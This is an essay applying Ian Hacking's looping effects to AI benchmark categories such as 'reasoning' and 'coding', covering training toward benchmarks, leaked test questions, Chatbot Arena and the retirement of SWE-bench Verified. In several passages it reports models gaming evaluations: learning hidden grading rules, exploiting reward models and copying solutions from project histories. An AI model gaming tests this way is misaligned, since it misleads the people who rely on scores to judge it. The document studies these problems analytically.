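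Tsou counts feedback as a looping effect only if it changes a significant number of the classification's members in a uniform way, so that experts have to revise the classification's meaning. If a diagnosis made some patients more withdrawn and the rest more outgoing, every patient would have changed, but doctors would have no new pattern to add to the description of the illness.

Tsou may be attacking a stronger claim than Hacking consistently made. Hacking wrote that the classifications of the social sciences are "mostly" interactive, and he warned repeatedly that no two cases would follow the same story. Tsou replies that Hacking's general statements about moving targets need the third step to hold in every case. The two agree about multiple personality, which Tsou counts as a real example of looping. Tsou's objection implies that nobody can conclude that a category is unstable merely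 because its members respond to it, without also finding the revision.

In Hacking's own example, schizophrenia, the revision is easier to find than its cause. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who named schizophrenia in 1908, paid little attention to hallucinations. Hacking conjectures that patients therefore felt free to report them, and that hallucinations became so common among patients that the psychiatrist Kurt Schneider put hearing voices at the top of his list of symptoms just before the Second World War. Hallucinations later lost their central place in the diagnostic manuals, as schizophrenia became an unwanted diagnosis. This order of events fits a looping effect, but it would also fit a history in which psychiatrists changed their theories for other reasons. Hacking presents no separate evidence about what patients were willing to say.

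Feedback can also make a category more stable. Khalidi notes that the philosopher Ron Mallon has emphasised this possibility, and Laimann (*Capricious Kinds*, 2020) argues that stabilising feedback also creates problems for knowledge. For example, teachers who believe that a group of pupils is bad at mathematics may teach them less of it. The category will then predict the pupils' results well, but only as long as the teachers keep acting on that belief.

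### Can anything other than people loop?

Hacking thought that looping effects occur only with kinds of people, which would exclude language models. In an early essay he considered the bacillus that causes tuberculosis. He wrote that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words," even though doctors use the BCG vaccine against the bacillus because they classify it as harmful.

Khalidi answers that words alone do not produce the effect in the human cases either. People developed 17 personalities only after psychiatrists had spread the concept of multiple personality, diagnosed people with it and treated them accordingly. In human and non-human cases alike, the effect comes from what people do with a classification. Hacking's example of the hyperactive children supports Khalidi, since the school acted on the classification by hanging the curtains and moving the desks.

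Hacking also replied that microbes are not aware of what people do to them, and in 1999 he set machines aside on similar grounds. Khalidi denies that looping requires awareness. Cooper, whom Tsou quotes, adds that bacteria are unique in responding to antibiotics, just as human kinds are unique in responding to their members' ideas. Hacking would need to explain why a response to ideas matters more.

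Khalidi's main non-human example is the dog. People judged some wolves to be tamer than others and bred the tamer ones, starting about 15,000 years ago by most estimates he cites. Over many generations this produced a new kind of animal, with social skills that let it communicate with people in ways wolves do not. People then needed new concepts, such as "dog" and eventually "golden retriever". "Domestic animal" was thus a self-fulfilling category, because people first had the idea of tame animals and then bred animals to fit it.

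The example is weakest for early domestication. On one theory, domestication began when wolves came to scavenge near human settlements, and they may have grown tamer before anyone thought of taming them. Khalidi also allows that early breeders may not have consciously chosen docile animals. If they did not, it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to a concept. *Kinds behaving badly* (Allen, 2018) shows that modern pedigree breeds avoid this problem. Breeders select and inbreed dogs because the dogs belong to a recognised breed. If inbreeding gives the breed a disability, people may broaden the breed's definition so that breeders can remove the harmful mutation. The classification is explicit, and people revise it because the dogs have changed.

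Hacking objected that such feedback works over many generations and not on individuals. Khalidi replies that owners also train individual dogs, and that a slower process can change a kind just as much. His answer matters for AI because a released model's weights stay fixed, so most changes appear in later models. Allen agrees with Khalidi that non-human kinds can loop, but argues that people can produce feedback in more ways than other things can, for instance by faking the properties of a kind.

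Cannabis is a more recent example, which the philosopher James Bogen raised against Hacking in 1988. Governments classified cannabis as an illegal drug in the twentieth century, and growers responded by moving to hidden sites and breeding strains with much more THC, the plant's main intoxicating compound. Tsou argues that the new varieties completed the loop because botanists had to fit them into their taxonomy. Most botanists recognise a single species and attribute its varieties to human cultivation, but others divide the plant into three species.

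The cannabis case is better evidence of feedback than of looping. Classifying cannabis as an illegal drug changed the plants, but botanists debated a different classification, the species *Cannabis sativa*. Under Tsou's definition, a looping effect requires people to revise the same classification that caused the change. Stronger strains might complete the loop if they led lawmakers to redefine the illegal drug, for example by setting a limit on THC.

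### What would count as a loop in AI

If Khalidi is right about dogs, a capability category could loop even though a language model is not a person. To show that a category has looped, researchers would need evidence that developers built models differently because of the category, that models changed as a group, and that people then revised the category because of that change.

To see how these conditions apply, suppose testers introduce a category called "spreadsheet work" and measure it with a benchmark in which models write formulas.

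If developers started training their models on formulas, that would count as an effect of the category only if they would not have done so without it. If office workers had already been asking for help with formulas, developers might have trained on them regardless of what the testers did. Better evidence would be a developer's statement that it chose training tasks to match the benchmark, or a sudden improvement in a skill that the benchmark tests but few customers use.

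A change in one company's model would not be enough. Khalidi makes a similar point about a surgeon who classifies a tumour as a carcinoma and therefore removes it, which usually has no effect on other carcinomas. For spreadsheet work, most developers' new models would have to get better at formulas, and in similar ways. They would also have to improve more at formulas than at other tasks, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Researchers would also need to keep the harness the same. Otherwise a rise in scores might reflect a change in the harness, just as the rise in the number of alters could reflect a more thorough search as well as a change in the patients.

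Now suppose that nearly every model writes formulas perfectly, so the benchmark no longer separates good models from bad ones. Testers therefore decide that "spreadsheet work" should mean building a complete budget from a short request. This completes the loop, because models changed in response to the category and that change led testers to redefine it. Redefining the category because offices had switched software would be a revision without a loop, like changing the definition of HIV after a scientific discovery.

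Writing harder formula problems would be a less clear case of looping. The benchmark would be new, but testers could still mean the same thing by "spreadsheet work", just as doctors can adopt a more sensitive test for HIV without changing what HIV is. If more models came to qualify as good at spreadsheets, Khalidi would count the change in membership as a minor form of looping, but Tsou requires a change in meaning. Tsou's requirement is more useful here because it identifies cases where old and new scores under the same heading measure different things. A buyer who saw models score 95% on spreadsheet work one year and 60% the next might think they had got worse, when in fact testers had started asking for budgets instead of formulas.

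## Training toward a named capability

AI developers describe in their own papers how they train models for categories such as "reasoning" and "coding". These papers are good evidence of classificatory feedback, but it is less clear how much the models change. Training a model for coding might make it a better programmer, or only raise its scores on the tests listed under "Coding".

### From a heading to training data

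A capability heading can cover very few tests. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it listed the model's results under "capabilities" that included "general", "reasoning", "math" and "code". According to Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), "general" meant a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google reported a score of 90%, against 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. Grill argues that companies partly construct capabilities by choosing tests and publicising the results, since belief in a capability attracts investment. This view of the headings is compatible with thinking that the model really could answer the questions. But a developer that wanted a better "general" score would have known to work on MMLU.

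For coding, developers have relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) point out that 46% of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5 gave results for only two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

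Developers then need training tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and the companies that supply their training environments. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a simulated website, and each task in it comes with an automatic grader. One common type is a copy of a software project with a bug to fix, much like a SWE-bench task. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the designers of popular benchmarks are probably the best people to build training tasks.

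Benchmarks also influence the text used in pretraining, even though models still learn only to predict the next token. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining text by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. Stability AI rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering.

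Finally, developers publish the new scores under the old heading. Shibaev and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-Coder, whose developers tested it on eight coding-related tasks. Five of these resembled SWE-bench, but the announcement described "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks".

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks shape the direction of research as well as measuring it, because work that raises a shared score is easier to publish and fund. They recall that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers turned away from neural networks because another method, support vector machines, did better on the benchmarks of the time.

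Still, developers might have trained models to program even if nobody had published a coding score, because customers pay for it and programs are easy to check automatically. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable, and therefore expected rapid growth in training for office work such as filing expense reports. The influence of benchmarks is easier to see in the choice of coding tasks. Many early environments copied the form of SWE-bench, though suppliers have since begun to add the issue trackers and editors that programmers use at work.

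### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes its training in unusual detail. It sorted its training data into "reasoning", which included mathematics, logic and programming, and "general". For reasoning data, the reward came from a fixed rule that checked the answers, while for general data it came from another neural network that estimated which responses people would prefer. The classification therefore directly affected how training changed the model. However, DeepSeek may have had little choice about what to put under "reasoning", since the fixed rule works only for tasks with checkable answers.

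DeepSeek first used these rewards on a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and each attempt received an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose 4 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question, so developers look for tasks that are hard but not impossible. Over the course of training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

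DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek began training the version it meant people to use by fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples. It then ran another round of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. The table gives some percentage scores from before and after that round, under DeepSeek's own headings.

| Benchmark | Heading | Before | After |
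|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (American mathematics contest) | Math | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | Math | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Code | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Code | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | Code | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | English | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | English | 71.7 | 72.0 |
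| ArenaHard (answering users' questions) | English | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Scores on the two mathematics contests rose by almost the same amount, while scores for following instructions and answering users barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the training had improved competition mathematics as a whole. But part of the rise was a recovery, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already scored 77.9% and 88.1% on the contests before DeepSeek started again with the conversational examples. Factual recall also improved by ten points, and few people would call that reasoning.

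The scores under "Code" changed less evenly. DeepSeek next fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included software-engineering data. Its Aider-Polyglot score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, but its LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified scores each rose by only about one point. DeepSeek says that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run, and that the finished model was therefore not much better at it than its predecessor.

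In the last stage, DeepSeek rewarded responses that people would probably prefer. To train the network that estimated those preferences, it had a model compare pairs of responses using the prompt format of ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a model also compares responses. The ArenaHard score then rose from 75.6% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek did not need the benchmark's questions for this. The responses may have become more helpful, or they may only have become better suited to that style of judging. DeepSeek used these rewards only for the final 400 steps because it had found that the model might learn to exploit them with longer training.

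### Dividing up a gain

A model's benchmark score can rise because the model has seen the questions, practised the format, improved across the whole category, or improved at everything. Scores on other tests can help distinguish these causes.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one coding benchmark in mind, and the score on that benchmark rises by 30 points. The score on a fresh coding test, which the developer could not have trained for, rises by 12, and the average on unrelated tests rises by 10. The simplest assumption is that the effects add up:

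gain on unrelated tests = general gain

gain on the fresh coding test = general gain + category gain

gain on the targeted benchmark = general gain + category gain + test gain.

The general gain is then 10 points, the category gain is 12 − 10 = 2, and the test gain is 30 − 12 = 18. The developer could truthfully announce a 30-point improvement under the heading "Coding", though only 2 of those points would be specific to coding.

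Another test could divide the 18 points further. Suppose the fresh test used a different format from the benchmark, and testers then wrote new questions in the benchmark's format. If the model gained 22 points on these, about 10 of the 18 points would come from familiarity with the format and the other 8 from familiarity with the original questions.

These sums are only a rough guide. An improvement that adds 10 points on one test may add 3 on a harder one, and a score already near 100% can barely rise. The category gain is especially uncertain because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the gain on the fresh test were wrong by 2 points, the true category gain could be 0 or 4.

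If the training had reshaped coding itself, the fresh test might instead have risen by 27 points, making the category gain 17 and the test gain only 3. One fresh test would not be enough evidence, since it might resemble the benchmark. Researchers would want large gains on several fresh coding tests of different types, from long repairs to short programs, and much smaller gains outside coding. If earlier models had been good at some of these tasks and bad at others, and the newly trained models were good at all of them, the training would have created a grouping that did not exist before. A comparison model with the same amount of training on other subjects would help show that the focus on coding was responsible.

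### Leaked questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect leaked test questions in base models, which have had only pretraining. Researchers showed each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though neither the questions nor the answers were in the prompt.

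Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval together with their official solutions, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and the model dropped from first to last among the four tested.

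That harsh adjustment reduces ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, although the model could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. However, the method counts only exact copies, so it misses questions that a model has memorized but does not reproduce word for word. The adjusted average therefore gives reason to doubt the original score, but it is a poor estimate of what the model can do.

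Models can also learn the hidden rules a benchmark uses to grade their work. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task never mentions them. While solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. An automatic judge produced these counts, and a model that knows music could guess some of the ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites stronger evidence from another investigation, in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after investigators edited tasks to contradict it.

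Researchers can screen their training data for leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. It checked for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It left out answers and private scoring criteria, so it would not catch a leak of hidden rules. It also would not catch new tasks that merely share a benchmark's format.

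Benchmark questions can leak into training data without classificatory feedback. The questions are often on the web, and a developer may collect them by accident. The model then changes because of the benchmark, although nobody has acted on the idea of coding or mathematics.

### Giving every model the same practice

Practice on a test's format is much harder to detect than leaked questions, and many developers see nothing wrong with it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. They compare it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

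They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Around that time, developers had begun to report methods that could amount to training on the test task. To allow for differences in computing power, the researchers fitted the equation

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the level below which models can only guess. Above that level, scores rise at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

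The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The models also moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

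There is good evidence that newer models' lead on MMLU came from the format. The usual version lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. In an alternative version, the model sees only the question, and researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on this version. Researchers usually score the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks in the second way, and newer models had no lead on either until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. If leaked questions had been the main cause, newer models should have done better in both formats. They had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge.

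The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. The newer models may really have been better at arithmetic problems, and the older ones may have caught up by learning to solve them too. In that case, the training developers gave the newer models had improved a real skill. The experiment shows that a large amount of practice could remove the newer models' advantage, but not that the advantage was an illusion.

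Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced this problem by giving models practice that required almost no supplied answers. They used reinforcement learning to train each model first on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared.

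The base model had seen only one answer, so its improvement must have come mostly from making better use of what it could already do. It might also have adapted to those particular questions, but in a separate check the models did about as well on questions they had not practised on. Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern in Llama models, which matters because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with meaningless rewards. One group kept its lead, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the solutions of its much stronger model. Training for mathematics can therefore give a model more than familiarity with the test, though many popular methods seem to add little beyond that familiarity.

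### The Chatbot Arena leaderboard

A benchmark without fixed questions should be harder to train for. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type whatever they like, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, which has models on the site.

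Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer could therefore get a higher score by chance just by submitting more versions. If 27 identical copies had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. This is not classificatory feedback, because the published score would improve without any change to the model.

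However, developers can use data from the site to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely available weights had received 29.7% combined. Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model on data of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena, and compared them with a version of Llama 3.1 on ArenaHard, which uses questions from the same site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively, but their MMLU scores did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, and cite Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

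MMLU did not improve, so the experiment rules out a large general gain. But it did not include an equivalent of the fresh test in the same category. MMLU measures knowledge, whereas Arena voters judge how well a model answers ordinary people's questions. Training on thousands of such questions might well make a model better at answering them anywhere. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask different people, on a different site, which responses they preferred.

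### Does training spread through a category?

Shibaev and colleagues did include other tests from the same category. They tested seven models that other groups had trained on examples of software repair like those in SWE-bench, using three tasks based on Django: writing a missing method (a small unit of a program), completing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one. Since so much of SWE-bench comes from Django, a model that had become better at programming should have improved on these tasks. They also used LiveCodeBench. The table gives the change in score, in points, for three of the seven models.

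| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. Across the other four tests, their scores rose in 10 cases and fell in 18. Skywork-SWE gained 31 points on the targeted benchmark and lost an average of about 1 point on the others, so under the additive assumptions almost all of its gain is specific to that benchmark. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing methods, which may be a sign of limited transfer.

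Shibaev and colleagues also trained their own models on each Django task separately. Every model improved at the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tests rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. Even within a single software project, training on one programming task did not reliably improve performance on another.

The seven models may have learned something broader than "the test". SWE-bench requires a model to search a whole project and decide what to change, whereas the Django tasks give it the relevant code. The models might have become better at repairing unfamiliar projects in general, which would matter a great deal to a company maintaining payroll software. Shibaev and colleagues did not test this. If it is true, the training strengthened a category narrower than coding but broader than one benchmark.

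The effects of training toward a capability may spread further when the training starts earlier. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected pretraining text to match one benchmark at a time. Each selection gave the best or tied-best score on its target. Text matched to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also improved scores on three other tests of knowledge. Text matched to Winogrande, a test of language understanding, raised scores on another such test but lowered them on MMLU. The gains and losses roughly followed the categories of knowledge and language understanding, so in these experiments targeting one benchmark did strengthen part of a category. When the researchers matched the text to many varied benchmarks at once, models improved on tests they had not targeted.

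Some evidence also suggests that narrow targeting does not explain most of what benchmarks measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks into those that developers optimise for and those that they do not, then estimated each model's capability separately from each set. The two estimates differed only slightly more than estimates from a random split. If developers were mainly training models to pass particular tests, the models should have looked much stronger on the first set. Either most training brings broad improvement, or developers now train on so many kinds of task that performance on the second set improves as well. However, the comparison combines all subjects in one estimate, so it could miss a change that affected only coding.

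## How the meaning of "reasoning" and "coding" has been revised

Training models toward "reasoning" or "coding" produces a looping effect only if people also revise what the word means because the models have changed. People have revised the meanings of both words since 2020, but there are three possible reasons.

The category may have been revised because developers trained models toward it until its old description no longer fitted them. Its test may have become too easy, so testers had to write a harder one. People may also have found a new technique or started to use models for new jobs. Only a revision caused by training toward the category is a looping effect. Such training can also make the category's test too easy, but under Tsou's definition there is a looping effect only if testers change what they mean by the ability.

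### Goodhart's law and circular evaluation

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) applies Hacking's looping effect to AI benchmarks. It argues that every benchmark rests on a theory of the ability it tests, and that this theory gradually becomes the accepted meaning of the ability as developers build models to do well on the benchmark.

He contrasts this with Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that become targets. Suppose a hospital wants to treat emergency patients quickly, and its managers measure how long each patient waits before a nurse speaks to them. Nurses start greeting people at the door, so the measured wait falls, but patients get treatment no sooner. The hospital's goal has not changed, and anyone who times how long patients wait for treatment can see that the measure no longer tracks it.

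The case would be circular, in Kalaitzidis's sense, if the staff came to mean "greeted quickly" when they said "treated quickly". Nobody would then notice a gap between the measure and the original goal, because nobody would be comparing them. Goodhart's law assumes a fixed target, whereas in a circular case measuring changes the target.

The two differ in how people respond when a benchmark score conflicts with other evidence. If they distrust the benchmark, they still have an idea of the ability that does not depend on it. If they dismiss the other evidence instead, they now define the ability by the benchmark.

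Kalaitzidis thinks AI is in the second situation. People assume that success on a benchmark carries over to the wider ability, so developers work on improving benchmark scores. People then stop counting whatever the benchmark cannot detect as part of the ability. He calls the result a structural ceiling, because researchers cannot see what their models lack if none of their tests reveal it.

Kalaitzidis's evidence is mostly conceptual argument. He does not trace the history of a benchmark or measure any models. His one detailed case is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously, without engineers managing their training. They suggest comparing how many attempts a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and counting how many hours of language the machine must hear to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a machine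 could do well on both measures without learning in the way the proposal describes. For example, its earlier training might have prepared it for the tasks. He would also cut off the machine's feedback from its surroundings partway through, to see whether its learning suffers, as it should if the machine really learns from feedback.

This criticism is reasonable, and the extra test would be an improvement. But a mismatch between a definition and a test at one point in time is not a looping effect, which is a sequence of changes. Kalaitzidis does not show that anyone trained models toward these tests, or that people then changed what they meant by "autonomous learning".

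Kalaitzidis also sets a demanding standard, under which a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the mechanism that the ability is supposed to involve. A company that wants working payroll software may not care about the mechanism. He says it would count against his method if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions as well as tests designed his way, but he has not yet made that comparison.

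If he is right, people should gradually lose the ability to see what their benchmarks miss. The history of "coding" is a good way to check this, because developers have publicly explained why they abandoned some of the best-known coding tests.

### "Coding" from functions to whole projects

The table lists some of the main tests behind the label.

| Test | Year | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
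|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | Complete one short function from a description | The function passes its tests |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | Fix a reported problem in a software project | The fix passes hidden tests and breaks nothing else |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2026 | Do a job through a computer's command line | The result passes its tests |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 2026 | Change a real software project | The project's maintainers would accept the change |

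HumanEval became too easy. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench*, a page on a site that tracks benchmarks, reports that leading models scored above 95% on it by 2023. That date may be wrong, since the same page dates a later decision by OpenAI about five months too early.

Some testers responded by keeping the task and making it harder. HumanEval+ checked the same functions more strictly, and LiveCodeBench used recent contest problems that models were unlikely to have seen. SWE-bench instead changed the task from writing single functions to repairing whole projects.

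If HumanEval had only been too easy, harder tests of the same sort would have been enough, so the move to whole projects needs another explanation. The most likely one is that programmers spend much of their time on existing software and wanted help with it, in which case a new use caused this revision.

Training models to code probably contributed to the change too, since few people would try whole projects on models that could not finish a function. This still differs from Hacking's account of multiple personality, where psychiatrists revised their description because patients no longer matched it. Better models made a broader test of coding practical, but they did not make the 2021 idea of coding wrong, since a model that completes every function correctly matches it better than earlier models did.

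Coding scores were already a guide for customers, and OpenAI soon made them a possible warning sign as well. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a screened version of SWE-bench as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to complete software-engineering tasks on its own was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

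### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had screened SWE-bench because many of its tasks were faulty. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026, progress on those 500 had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

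Many tests still rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned. In another, the task described one fault but the tests checked for three.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Scores may have risen more slowly because few solvable problems remained, even if models were still getting better at programming.

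The other reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task did not specify, and linked it to a later version of the software.

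OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the test, because Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher on it than GPT-5.2, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. But anyone can check the faulty tasks OpenAI published, and its evidence of leaks counts against its own model too. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

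OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

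These figures suggest that some of the success was not ordinary programming. OpenAI's automated review classified 72.6% of the tasks as sound and another 4.1% as having tests too lax to catch incomplete work. A model that passed only tasks in these two groups would score at most 76.7%, or 75.3% using the human reviewers' figures. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. It could have done so by guessing the missing details or having seen the solutions.

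None of this required a change in what "coding" means. OpenAI compared the scores with what it called "real-world software development abilities" and concluded that the scores were misleading. It was still judging them against the same idea of coding ability, so the episode fits Goodhart's law better than Kalaitzidis's circularity. But Goodhart's law explains only part of the episode, because some tests were faulty from the start and some answers could have leaked without anyone aiming for a high score.

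### What "coding" means in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives a current definition of "coding". Since November 2026, the index has been the average of three scores. FrontierCode tests agents on changing software projects, Terminal-Bench on working through the command line, and SWE-Atlas-QnA on answering questions about how existing software behaves.

Artificial Analysis launched this index in May and had revised it seven times by November, but it always covered the same three types of work. Most revisions changed the grading or substituted a harder test, but two went further. In June, the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with longer software-engineering jobs, and in October it started to ask whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. An attempt now scores zero if it fails any essential check, however many tests it passes.

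Changes in how people use agents explain the longer jobs fairly well. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes how users began to give agents harder work, with longer running times and vaguer instructions. It also mentions near-perfect scores on earlier tests and possible leaks, so those tests needed replacing anyway.

The maintainers' standard is a better candidate for a looping effect. Suppose testers defined good coding as passing automated tests, and developers therefore trained models to pass them. If models learned to pass without writing good software, and testers responded by redefining good coding, the loop would be complete. There are signs of this kind of trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from projects'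 records of past changes.

However, programmers expected software to be good enough for others to accept long before anyone trained a language model. Testers may have found a better way to measure what they already meant by "coding". Artificial Analysis defines reward hacking as earning a reward "without demonstrating the capability the task measures", which makes sense only if the capability is different from the score.

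The meaning of "coding" has changed more clearly through Terminal-Bench. Its tasks include processing medical claims, transcribing music and designing mechanical parts. A model works on them by running commands and writing programs, but the customer may want only a drawing or a corrected record. "Coding" used to mean making software, and here it also means writing programs to do other work. New uses seem to have caused this change, since agents that can run programs are useful far beyond software companies.

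A broad category also makes an average harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that an agent can be good at explaining software but worse at changing it, or the reverse, and advises readers to look at the separate scores as well as the average.

Kalaitzidis could accept most of this history and still defend a weaker claim. Testers have replaced one benchmark after another, but nearly always with defined tasks that someone can grade soon after the model finishes. Whether a program will still be easy to maintain in five years matters a great deal to the company that owns it, but these tests can at best estimate that. If his ceiling exists, it should appear in qualities like this.

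### "Reasoning" from questions to a way of answering

Around 2020, tests of reasoning were mostly short questions, such as the logic questions in LogiQA. In another test, models chose which of two options best explained a short story, which requires common sense about people and events. Models did not have to show their working.

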